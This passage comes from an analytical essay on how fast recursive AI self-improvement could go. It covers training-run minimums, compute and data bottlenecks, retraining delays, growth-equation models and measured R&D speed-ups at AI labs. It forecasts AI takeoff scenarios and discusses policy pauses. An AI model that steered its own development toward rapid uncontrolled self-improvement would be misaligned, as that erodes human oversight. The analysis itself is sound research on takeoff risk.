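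Most of the experiments were small, and it is harder to assess how much that matters. Karpathy's changes carried over to a larger model, and the methods that Chen and colleagues' agents found worked on models up to 4.7 times the original size, but leading models are far bigger. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) find mixed evidence on whether such results would carry over to models of that size, but note that researchers can already make some predictions from very small models and might get better at it.

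Chan and colleagues also mention that AI could improve without waiting for a new model if developers kept post-training the same one. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 comes closest to that among these experiments. To turn it into a loop, Sonnet would have had to make Opus better at research, and Opus would then have had to do the same for its own next version. Nobody in these experiments tried that with a large model.

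## What sets the minimum time for one round of improvement?

If Opus had gone on to improve its own next version, the speed of the loop would have depended on the slowest steps that nobody could skip. A round involves finding a change worth making, building the new version and testing it. Steps that run side by side don't add to the total, but steps that need each other's results do. How long the building takes depends on what changes:

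| What changes | How long it has taken | Source or example |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffold | About 8 hours per version, including tests | Darwin Gödel Machine |
| The model, through fine-tuning | 26 minutes | Muennighoff and colleagues |
| The model, through reinforcement learning | 4 hours at chess; up to a few months for a leading language model | AlphaZero; OpenAI's o3 |
| The model, through pretraining | 3 months or more | Chan and colleagues |
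| The chip design | About 2 years between generations | Nvidia's announcements in 2020, 2022 and 2024 |
| The supply of chips | Years | Chan and colleagues |
| The data centres | Years | Chan and colleagues |

Companies rarely publish how long their reinforcement learning takes, so the figure for o3 is only a rough upper limit, based on the four months between o1 and o3. Chan and colleagues say they lack direct evidence on how much slow steps would hold back an intelligence explosion. We can still infer some limits from how each step works.

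AI already helps to design chips, but a better design speeds nothing up until a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them. Fodor argues more generally in *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* that a superintelligent system might know how to build much faster factories, but would first have to build them using the existing slow ones. A takeoff within days would therefore have to run on existing chips and get its gains from software.

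### How short could a pretraining run be?

The length of a training run follows from three numbers:

run time = operations needed / (number of chips × operations per second per chip)

Suppose a run needs 10^26 operations and each chip performs 4 × 10^14 a second, which is about 40% of the theoretical peak of an Nvidia H100. The run takes 29 days on 100,000 chips and just under three days on a million. Finishing in an hour would require about 69 million chips.

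Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. This figure comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, as reported in Chinese in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, credits many recent gains to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. McCandlish says Anthropic now wants regulation of large developers to start at 10^25 operations. The same 100,000 chips could finish a 10^25-operation run in less than three days.

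So a three-month training run is a choice, not a minimum. A longer run gets a better model out of the same chips, and a company needs its other chips for research and customers. At the speed assumed here, about 32,000 chips could do 10^26 operations in 90 days.

Extra chips can shorten a training run only so far. Training is a long series of small corrections, and more chips can speed up each one but can't make them all at once. For each correction, the chips divide up a batch of text, calculate how the model's parameters should change to predict it better, and combine their results into one update. The next correction starts from the updated model, so it can't begin until that update is complete.

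Developers can reduce the number of steps by putting more text in each batch. This helps a lot at first, because a small batch gives only a rough idea of the best correction. Once the estimate is good, more text adds little. A common simplified model is

steps needed = S × (1 + C/B)

text processed = T × (1 + B/C)

where B is the batch size, S is the smallest possible number of steps, T is the smallest possible amount of text, and C is the "critical" batch size at which both are double their minimum. If a developer goes from the critical size to a batch ten times larger, the run needs 45% fewer steps but has to process five and a half times as much text. Most of the extra computing is wasted.

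The chips also need time to exchange results. A model with a trillion parameters needs a trillion corrections at every step, which is about two terabytes of data at two bytes each. As an invented example, say that the 29-day run has 250,000 steps and that each exchange takes half a second, however many chips there are:

| Chips | Calculation per step | Exchange per step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|
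| 100,000 | 10 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 30 days |
| 1 million | 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 4.3 days |
| 10 million | 0.1 seconds | 0.5 seconds | 1.7 days |
| Unlimited | None | 0.5 seconds | 1.4 days |

Better networks would shorten the time chips spend exchanging results, and chips can exchange them less often if the developer accepts less progress per step. But as long as the steps have to happen in order, adding chips can't reduce the total time below some minimum.

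Fodor's parallelisation argument implies such a limit. He adds that finding a way to divide an algorithm among many chips would take a long time, and that a new AI could help only as far as its first, limited hardware allowed. He therefore expects algorithms and hardware to improve gradually, with progress in each allowing progress in the other. Language model training has proved easier to divide than this suggests, since developers already spread single runs over tens of thousands of chips. For a run of 10^26 operations, his argument supports a minimum of perhaps a day or two rather than months, and a smaller run could be shorter.

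### Would AI researchers have to queue for chips?

Before a long training run, developers have to find out which changes are worth including. If AI took over this work, there would be no shortage of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could run enough AI to do the work of between 2 million and 200 million human researchers, if expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's models. But the AI researchers would need chips for their experiments as well as the chips they run on.

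The number of experiments they could run depends on how large each one has to be. With 100,000 chips set aside for tests and a full training run of 10^26 operations, the figures are:

| Size of each test compared with the full run | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| A tenth | 1 every 3 days |
| A hundredth | 3 or 4 a day |
| A thousandth | 35 a day |
| A millionth | 35,000 a day |

Each of Karpathy's five-minute experiments ran on one chip and used about a billionth of 10^26 operations. The same 100,000 chips could run nearly 29 million of them a day. That would be enough to keep two million AI researchers busy if tests that small were informative, but the researchers would spend nearly all their time waiting if each test needed a hundredth of the compute of a full run.

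In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of chips. They gathered figures on staff, pay, chip rental prices and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 data points covers one company in one year.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When computing gets cheaper relative to researchers, companies buy more computing per researcher. A strong response suggests that one can easily replace the other. Economists call the strength of this response the elasticity of substitution, σ:

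log(computing per researcher) = σ × log(pay / price of computing) + a constant

If σ is above 1, researchers and computing are substitutes, so a large supply of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits what the other can achieve. Whitfill and Wu combine the two in a standard formula:

research effort = (a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

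Here K is computing for research, L is the amount of research labour, and a is the weight given to computing. The value of σ makes an enormous difference. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in researchers and no extra chips would have these effects:

| σ | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 2.58 | 330-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold |
| 0.5 | Just under 2-fold |
| 0 | None |

Whitfill and Wu got results near both ends of this table. When they measured computing in operations, σ was 2.58. They then measured it by how many experiments close to the size of a leading model each company could run, because larger models may need larger tests, and σ was −0.10. Their model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

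The two results differ because a computing operation became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, while leading models grew so fast that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than pay did. More efficient algorithms would not solve the problem of rising experiment prices, because they make experiments cheaper but also let the company train a more capable model, so the cost of an experiment relative to that of the model stays the same.

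The second version seems closer to the real question, since a test too small to predict the full run is of little use. But it depends more on the weakest data. The companies had not published how much computing they used for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of what they used for training. That ratio came from a single news report about OpenAI in 2024. Because the ratio is fixed, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Their data also end before AI agents were doing much of the research.

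Tom Davidson, a researcher at the non-profit Forethought, doubts that a lack of chips would prevent an intelligence explosion. The paper he wrote with Chan and others suggests that researchers short of chips could learn to predict more from small tests, reduce the computing each test needs, move to methods that need less computing, or find improvements that need no experiments.

Better prediction looks the most promising of these. If AI systems doing research could rely on tests a ten-thousandth the size of the full run, while human researchers need tests a thousandth the size, the AI systems could run ten times as many tests on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second model allows for this kind of extrapolation, but it changes their conclusion only if AI becomes better at extrapolating than people are now. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than human experts did, which suggests that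 AI could become better, although the tasks were far smaller than training a leading model.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) acknowledges that another shortage of computing could be more serious. Some algorithms bring large gains only when developers also train larger models. If progress would have been half as fast without the growth in model size, r, the returns to research effort, would be half as high as it looks. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. Halving these estimates would put them all below 1, the level below which progress fades.

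AI companies have much better evidence on this than outsiders do. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the published report, so outsiders can't judge how strong that finding is.

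### Could new data take longer than training?

Developers might have enough chips but lack suitable data. They might need more data of a kind they already have, better data, or data on skills that their existing data doesn't cover.

The amount of data is probably the least serious of these problems for a takeoff driven by software. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. Forethought answers that better software lets a model reach the same ability with less data, and that researchers can reuse the same data in every experiment. AI can also write new training text quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough chips to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. At that rate, a trillion tokens would take about two and a half hours.

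Writing text that is better than anything people have written is harder. To train AI up to the level of the best human experts, developers can pay those experts for demonstrations or have the AI reproduce complex software that people have already built. Above that level, the AI would need a lot of computing time to produce better examples itself. It could still learn from difficult problems whose answers a machine can check, since setting and checking such problems is often easier than solving them.

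A lack of training data could also slow down an AI that invents a new design. Models work well with the transformer because they trained on millions of articles, tutorials and programs that discuss or use it. If AI replaced the transformer with something better, no such material would exist yet. Today's models need far more examples than people do, so an AI that was excellent at working with the old design might be mediocre at working with its own invention. It could write thousands of examples of the new design in use, but that would take time and computing power.

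Forethought expects both problems to slow an intelligence explosion by about the same factor at every stage. For example, each step might take 50% longer, but the steps could still get shorter over time. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total length. This estimate is a judgement, and it depends heavily on the "same factor" assumption. Even if that assumption is right, we wouldn't know whether data problems would turn one day into two or one year into two.

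Data from outside the computer can set a firmer minimum. Forethought imagines 1,000 people in one job recording their screens and surroundings for four months, which would give AI about 300 years of experience. A million people could record as much in about three hours. But each recording would be too short to show a project that takes a week, or whether a decision made in the first hour turned out well. An AI that needed such examples would have to wait for them, however many people took part.

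### How much trial and error is unavoidable?

Fodor expects that fitting subsystems together would take a lot of trial and error. He argues more broadly that scientific and engineering projects "simply do not work over timescales that short", meaning days or weeks.

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives an idea of what takes up the time. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to less than two, a 33-fold speed-up achieved in 82 steps, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. METR estimated that each 1% gain took about 16 hours of human work, and two leading contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speed-up equals about 350 successive gains of 1%, so at that rate the effort took around 5,600 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work.

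This supports Fodor's view that trial and error takes up most of the time. But the trials were short. Even if each of the 82 successful versions had trained for 45 minutes, one after another, they would have taken less than 62 hours in total. The rest of the two years was spent thinking, programming, making failed attempts and waiting for volunteers to have time. Agents could do much of this work faster and try many ideas at once.

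In principle, agents might find a similar series of improvements in days. The agents METR tested in mid-2026 fell far short of this. They started from a version that people had already optimised heavily, and each could spend up to $10,000. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training 1% and 1.5% faster, respectively. Newer models may do much better, but people have already found the easy gains on this task.

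Fodor allows an exception to his claim about the speed of science. He says the timescale might change if someone could run a human-level mind much faster than real time. He was thinking of computer simulations of human brains, which Bostrom expected to arrive after human-level AI. But AI agents that finish days of human work within hours fit the exception just as well.

Fodor's argument about experiments is stronger outside computing. A superintelligent system would have to test a new material or medicine in the physical world, and he thinks computer simulations could replace only a small part of this testing. However, he uses the argument to show that such a system couldn't quickly gain power over the world. Improving AI software mostly requires experiments on computers, so it could happen much faster. Fitting the parts of a large system together would still be slow if faults appeared only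 after days of use.

### Is pretraining the limiting part at all?

Pretraining is the slowest software step in the table at the start of this section, but developers don't have to repeat it in every round. The usual measure of progress in pretraining is loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Kaplan points out that loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. IT之家 lists OpenAI models' losses beside their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses internally:

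| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models improved by 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4.5 had much better pretraining but scored lower than o3. Claude's score rose from 130 to 140 between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, although their losses were nearly identical. Pretraining therefore can't have been the bottleneck during those periods.

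OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, nevertheless considers pretraining the key to progress in AI. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he describes later training as bringing out abilities that pretraining has created. For example, GPT-4 could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which encouraged OpenAI to develop reasoning models. Pachocki adds that major new abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared as loss fell below 0.8.

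Both views may be right about different periods. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads OpenAI's figures as showing that nearly all its progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. So a developer might complete several quick rounds of post-training on one model, and need a new pretraining run only when those rounds yield little improvement.

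Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to postpone pretraining its next leading model by at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment, helps show how much one pretraining run matters. In a takeoff model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, the postponement delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), who reports this result in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks it is a slight underestimate.

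A six-week pause delays a new model by less than six weeks, mainly because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says that smaller-scale research will make up for some of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). A simple calculation, much cruder than the AI Futures Project's model, illustrates this. Chan and colleagues use an estimate that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months. At that pace, six weeks of research makes training 24% more efficient. A run that would have taken 90 days then reaches the same result in 73, so the new model arrives 25 days late instead of 42.

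Those 25 days cost even less than they seem to, because the company still has its previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, give this as the reason why another kind of delay has a limited effect in the same takeoff model. Research carries on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. If the new model would have made research faster by a fraction g, then

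delay to later progress = days without the new model × g / (1 + g)

For a model that would have made research 10% faster, the 25 days cost 2.3 days, close to the AI Futures Project's figure.

Other restrictions have much larger effects in the group's estimates. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using each new leading model for capabilities research. Lifland expects that doing this throughout a takeoff would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, because the wait would apply to one model after another. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that limiting capabilities research to 15% of companies' computing would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. The company they use as an example devotes 64% of its computing to this research.

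These are forecasts from a model, not observations, but they suggest that the computing available for research limits progress far more than the start date of any one pretraining run. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) likewise concludes that limiting pretraining alone would slow AI down less than other proposals would. But this could change depending on how much each new model speeds up research. If the postponed model would have doubled the speed of research, getting it 25 days late would delay research by 12.5 days.

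## Can each round shorten the next until rounds take hours?

Leading models now take months to build, but a model that doubled the speed of research would bring its successor sooner. If each successor sped up research again, each round of improvement could be shorter than the last. A takeoff could then reach a pace of days, and rounds might eventually take hours.

Eth and Davidson (2025) illustrate the idea with a toy model in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* One AI system writes one research paper a month on a fixed stock of chips. The first two papers double the efficiency of AI, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs. The next doubling takes three papers, because the easiest ideas came first, but two AIs can write three papers in a month and a half. Each later doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before but has twice as many AIs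 to write them, so it takes 75% as long.

The doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and their total never exceeds eight months. In theory, AI becomes infinitely efficient at that point. If each doubling needed three times as many papers as the last, the doublings would take 2 months, 3 months, 4.5 months and so on, and progress would slow.

Even in the accelerating version, the first doubling to take less than a day is the sixteenth. When it begins, efficiency has already risen about 33,000-fold, and only about three days of the eight months remain.

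### The growth equation

Models of this feedback often use one equation:

rate at which A grows = k × A^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability and k is a constant. If r is 1, A grows exponentially and every doubling takes the same time. If r is above 1, each doubling takes 1/2^(r − 1) times as long as the one before, which is half as long when r = 2. The doubling times then add up to a finite total, so A passes every finite level before a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity.

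In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord shows where r comes from in models based on economics. Research output depends on the number of researchers raised to a power λ, which is below 1 if they duplicate each other's work. It also depends on A raised to the power 1 − β, where β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to their efficiency, A. Combining these gives

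r = 1 + λ − β

so growth is explosive whenever λ is larger than β. Ord points out that A in these models measures how cheaply AI can do research, so they describe an explosion of labour more than one of intelligence.

Eth and Davidson define r, the returns to research effort, as the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. The threshold is 1 for both r and the exponent in the growth equation, but their other values differ. For example, an r of 3 corresponds to an exponent of 1.67.

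An exponent above 1 doesn't mean that doublings soon take less than a day. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the equation gives:

| Exponent | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Growth before a doubling takes less than a day | Time until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Never happens | Never happens |
| 1.2 | 87% | 33 million-fold | 7 months |
| 1.5 | 71% | 1,000-fold | 99 days |
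| 2 | 50% | 32-fold | 58 days |

With an exponent of 1.2, AI would have to become 33 million times as capable on the chosen measure before its capability could double in a day. Nobody knows whether a fixed stock of chips allows that much improvement. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects real capability to become infinite. The claim is only that the equation might fit for a while, until some limit applies.

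Progress can also accelerate without heading for a singularity. Ord describes a measure that grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, the measure's doubling time would take more than 17 years to fall to one day.

Whether it matters that A becomes infinite depends on what A measures. Suppose A is the average time a system works before making a mistake. That average becomes infinite if the system stops making mistakes. This could happen on a narrow set of tasks without the system getting better at harder ones.

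### Solomonoff's shrinking doublings

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff described an early version of the feedback argument. In Ord's simplified retelling, computers double in speed every two years, and AI systems running on those computers do the research that makes the next ones faster. After the first doubling, the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year. The third takes six months, and so on. The total is

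2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than 30 days, because some step in building the next version takes that long:

| Doubling | No minimum | 30-day minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 years | 2 years |
| 2nd | 1 year | 1 year |
| 3rd | 6 months | 6 months |
| 4th | 3 months | 3 months |
| 5th | 46 days | 46 days |
| 6th | 23 days | 30 days |
| 10th | 34 hours | 30 days |
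| 11th | 17 hours | 30 days |
| 20th | 2 minutes | 30 days |

Without a minimum, the eleventh doubling is the first to take less than a day. It starts about 34 hours before the four years end, when speed has already risen about a thousandfold. Speed then rises to infinity in the time left.

The versions with and without the minimum are identical for almost three years and eleven months. With the minimum, growth then settles into one doubling every 30 days. The computers reach a thousandfold gain after about 4.3 years instead of just under four, a delay of only three and a half months. The minimum makes much more difference later, when a millionfold gain comes 13 months after the version without a minimum reaches infinity.

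The original calculation, in Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), is slower. He assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years, and that this progress speeds up in proportion to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial. His equations reach infinity after about 4.5 to 21.5 years, depending on how much people spend on artificial scientists. His main example takes about 11 years.

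Solomonoff thought it very likely that the community of computer scientists could grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. By his equations, a community of that size would still take about three weeks to double again. To double in a day, it would have to be about 2,100 times its original size. He also warned that an infinity like this in science usually means the equations are breaking down.

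His loop runs through hardware, so each round would also have to wait for factories to make the new chips.

### What changes when improvement comes in rounds

The growth equation assumes that every tiny gain in capability immediately speeds up the search for the next one. But a better training method doesn't make AI researchers more capable until a model trained with it starts work. Ord compares this delay to the one in feedback between a microphone and its speaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the sound gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second. We can usually ignore steps that short, but a step in AI development can last months.

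To see how much this matters, take a system with a capability of 1 that follows the growth equation with r = 2 and k = 1. With instantaneous feedback, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. Now suppose that the gains arrive only at the end of each unit:

new capability = old capability + (old capability)²

After one unit the system has doubled to 2, and it then grows to 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. This growth is very fast, but capability is still finite after any number of rounds.

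Ord next lets the length of the rounds vary. He writes T₁ for the generation time of the first round, T₂ for that of the second, and so on. He proves that capability becomes infinite in a finite time if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

- The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a limited period.
- Capability grows beyond every limit as the rounds continue.

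Both conditions must hold, however easily one of them is met. If the first round takes 30 days and each later round takes half as long as the one before, all the rounds fit into 60 days, and adding just one point of capability per round is enough for infinite growth within that time. But if round n takes 30/n days (30, 15, 10, 7.5 and so on), the total length of the rounds has no limit, so capability stays finite at every date, however much each round adds.

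A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity. If no round can take less than a day, at most 365 rounds fit into a year, and each adds a finite amount. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero, so he expects that growth would normally accelerate without becoming infinite.

This argument is strong against infinite growth but much weaker against takeoff within days. If round n lasts 30/n days, the rounds never produce a singularity, but each one takes less than a day after the first 30, which last about 120 days altogether. After about seven months, each round takes less than an hour.

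Even rounds of a fixed length can produce very fast growth if each one brings a larger proportional gain than the last. Suppose every round in the invented example above takes 30 days. The fifth round raises capability from 1,806 to about 3.3 million, which is nearly 11 doublings, or an average of one every 2.8 days. The whole gain would arrive at the end of the round. So a minimum generation time keeps growth slow only if the gain per round also stays modest.

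Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, finds a similar limit with a different kind of model, in which research continues all the time but an improvement takes a fixed delay to make research more productive. A reproduction number, R, compares how strongly a small improvement boosts later research with how much harder the next improvements have become. The effects of a small improvement grow if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. More research effort makes them grow faster, but only up to a limit:

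highest growth rate = ln R / delay

If R is 2 and the delay is half a year, the effect of an improvement can't double in less than half a year. For it to double in a day with the same R, the delay would have to be a day.

Here too, the limit applies to compounding, not to how far capability can move in a given time. In the fastest of Burtsev's main scenarios, AI goes from roughly human level to superintelligence in 0.45 years, slightly less than the half-year delay. Without feedback, the same step takes 72 years. Burtsev chose the feedback strength and the positions of both levels for illustration, so the 0.45 years is not a forecast.

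### How long the shortening itself takes

Ord suggests that an intelligence explosion might have several phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace. AI then takes over more of the work and shortens the rounds, so the growth rate rises. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster machine pace. Finally, capability levels off near some ceiling.

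The phase in which rounds get shorter has to include the early, long ones. If every round is shorter than the last by the same fraction, then

time until a round lasts T = (length of first round − T) / fraction cut from each round

Suppose the first round takes 90 days and each one is 10% shorter than the last. It takes 43 rounds, or about 2.4 years, before a round takes less than a day. If each round is half as long as the last, reaching that point takes about six months. If each round is 90% shorter, the first three last 90 days, 9 days and 22 hours, so reaching that point still takes more than three months.

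A whole takeoff could happen within days only if rounds were already very short when AI reached human level, or if a single round took AI most of the way. An explosion that began with 90-day rounds could still end with a burst of progress lasting hours, but people would have had months to notice that it had begun.

Progress after that depends on how short rounds can get. A large training run takes roughly a day or two at minimum. If a complete round took only that long and doubled capability each time, a thousandfold gain would take 10 to 20 days. With a 10% gain per round, it would take between about ten weeks and five months. Finding the improvements and testing the new model would add to both figures unless that work could overlap with training.

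### How much would retraining slow an explosion?

Eth and Davidson expect long training runs to delay a software intelligence explosion but not prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Suppose runs start at two months and training becomes 30 times as efficient. A developer could use a factor of three to finish in 20 days and the remaining factor of ten to train a more capable model.

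In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which he describes as a rough research note, Tom Davidson estimates the size of the delay. He assumes that AI has fully automated AI research. His central estimate, ignoring retraining, is that software has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles, which corresponds to an exponent of 1.2 in the growth equation. He thinks anything from two to more than ten doublings is possible.

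Davidson then treats each round as two steps, improving the software and then retraining the AI. For a round to take half as long, both steps must. Five doublings of software halve the time for the first step. To halve the time for the second, developers have to use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computing, rather than to make the AI smarter. The pace of progress therefore doubles after six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

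Under the growth equation, if the first doubling takes 30 days, the complete series of doublings takes 232 days when the pace doubles after every five doublings. It takes 275 days, or 19% longer, when the pace doubles after every six.

Retraining slows an explosion much more in the scenarios where it would otherwise be fastest. If a single doubling of software were enough to double the pace, retraining would raise the number of doublings needed from one to two, and the series would take 102 days instead of 60.

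Davidson's spreadsheet models give a larger delay. They start just after developers finish a 100-day training run for the first AI that can do all the research. By then, algorithms are doubling in efficiency about once a month, roughly ten times as fast as in early 2025. In one version, all the computing power from that training run goes into research, and every improvement takes effect immediately. In the other, half goes into research and half into continually training the AI.

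The second version starts slowly because the AI has already had 100 days of training. After 60 more days, new training is four times as efficient as at the start, but the AI's total effective training has risen by only about 60%. So the AI isn't much better at research yet and takes longer to find the next improvements.

This table gives the number of months until software becomes infinitely good on paper. Davidson uses that as the end of the explosion, although a real one would reach some other limit first:

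| Software doublings before the pace doubles | No retraining | Retraining, first run 30 days | Retraining, first run 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 2 | 3 | Not calculated | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes the explosion take about three times as long if the first training run takes 100 days, and about twice as long if it takes 30. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months if training runs still last about 100 days when it begins, but that this becomes much more plausible if runs have already fallen to a month or less.

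The 20% estimate is much lower because it assumes that developers shortened their training runs as software progress sped up. By the time progress was ten times as fast, runs would already be short and would cause little delay. The spreadsheet instead combines tenfold faster progress with runs as long as today's. That fits a world in which AI takes over research suddenly, before developers have had any reason to shorten training. A sudden start would therefore leave developers with the longest training runs to overcome, even though it might seem to favour a fast takeoff.

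Forethought's estimates omit some things that could speed up the explosion. Developers could make a finished model cheaper to run, or improve it through post-training, without training a new one from scratch. Davidson accepts that large gains of this kind could allow a very fast takeoff. He also notes that the two-step calculation leaves out research that continues while a model is training. But he assumes that developers can shorten training as planned by dividing it among enough chips. If they can't, retraining could cause a much longer delay.

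The column without retraining gives some idea of the effect of immediate improvements, since Davidson considers it suitable for better prompts, tools and running efficiency, and perhaps for fine-tuning. Its shortest time is still 1.3 months, so a takeoff within days would need more extreme assumptions than any he tried, even if every improvement took effect at once. Each explosion would be much faster than its average near the end, but only after weeks or months of visible acceleration.

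Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, later built a model with a variant in which developers use some software progress to speed up training runs. The variant did not change their overall conclusions about the size of an explosion.

### Why the quickest loops may level off

Some loops already take hours or less. Ord mentions AI that redesigns its own scaffold, where a round could last seconds. He expects such loops to run out of improvements quickly if nothing else about the AI changes, because a scaffold is only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. They might make some progress, but he thinks they are very unlikely to take off.

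This loop might come close to meeting the time condition in Ord's theorem, but it would fail the growth condition. If each round took an hour and the gains started at 10% and halved each round, the system would be about 21% better after a day, and further rounds would add almost nothing. If each round took a second, the system would only reach the same level sooner.

The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrote its own scaffold around a fixed language model for two weeks, which was too short to show whether its gains would level off.

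A quick loop could also restart whenever a slower one produced a new model, since a better model may be able to use a scaffold in ways the old one couldn't. Progress would then come in bursts of hours or days, separated by the time it took to train the next model. For the bursts to merge into a continuous takeoff, the quick loop would have to improve the model too. Post-training is the most likely way to do that, and it is one of the main things missing from Davidson's estimates.

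In an interview recorded in July 2026, Ord told Wiblin that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he stressed the word "probably". He argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that progress could become dangerously fast even without an intelligence explosion. Doubling every 30 days, as in Solomonoff's example with a minimum, is about a 4,600-fold gain each year.

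Progress could become much faster without continuing to accelerate. If AI made its own development ten times as fast and the speed then stayed constant, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace. Safety research and decisions within companies might not speed up nearly as much. If a developer released a new model every three months, each release would contain two and a half years of progress at the human pace, and society would have fewer chances to learn from the problems of the systems in between.

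## How far are measured and forecast speeds from days?

A takeoff within days would require AI development to speed up by much more than a factor of ten. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden estimate that the effective compute used to develop AI has recently grown about tenfold a year. That is 3.3 doublings a year, or one every 110 days. Effective compute would have to grow about 110 times as fast to double every day, and 365 times as fast to fit a year's progress into a day.

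| Speed compared with recent progress | Doubling time | Time for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 110 days | 3 years |
| 2 times | 55 days | 18 months |
| 10 times | 11 days | 3.6 months |
| 30 times | 3.7 days | 5 weeks |
| 110 times | 1 day | 10 days |
| 365 times | 7 hours | 3 days |

The last column is roughly the time needed for another step like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

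Part of the recent growth came from buying more chips, which would take too long to contribute to a takeoff within days. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill attribute about a threefold gain each year to better algorithms. At that rate, software progress alone produces a doubling about every 230 days, and would have to be about 230 times as fast to produce one every day. Davidson and Houlden count more kinds of software progress, including fine-tuning and scaffolds, and assume a doubling every three months, which would have to speed up about 90-fold to become daily.

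### Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast

The best measurement of a recent speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, studied internal data on test scores, computing and staffing, and held about 15 interviews. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score.

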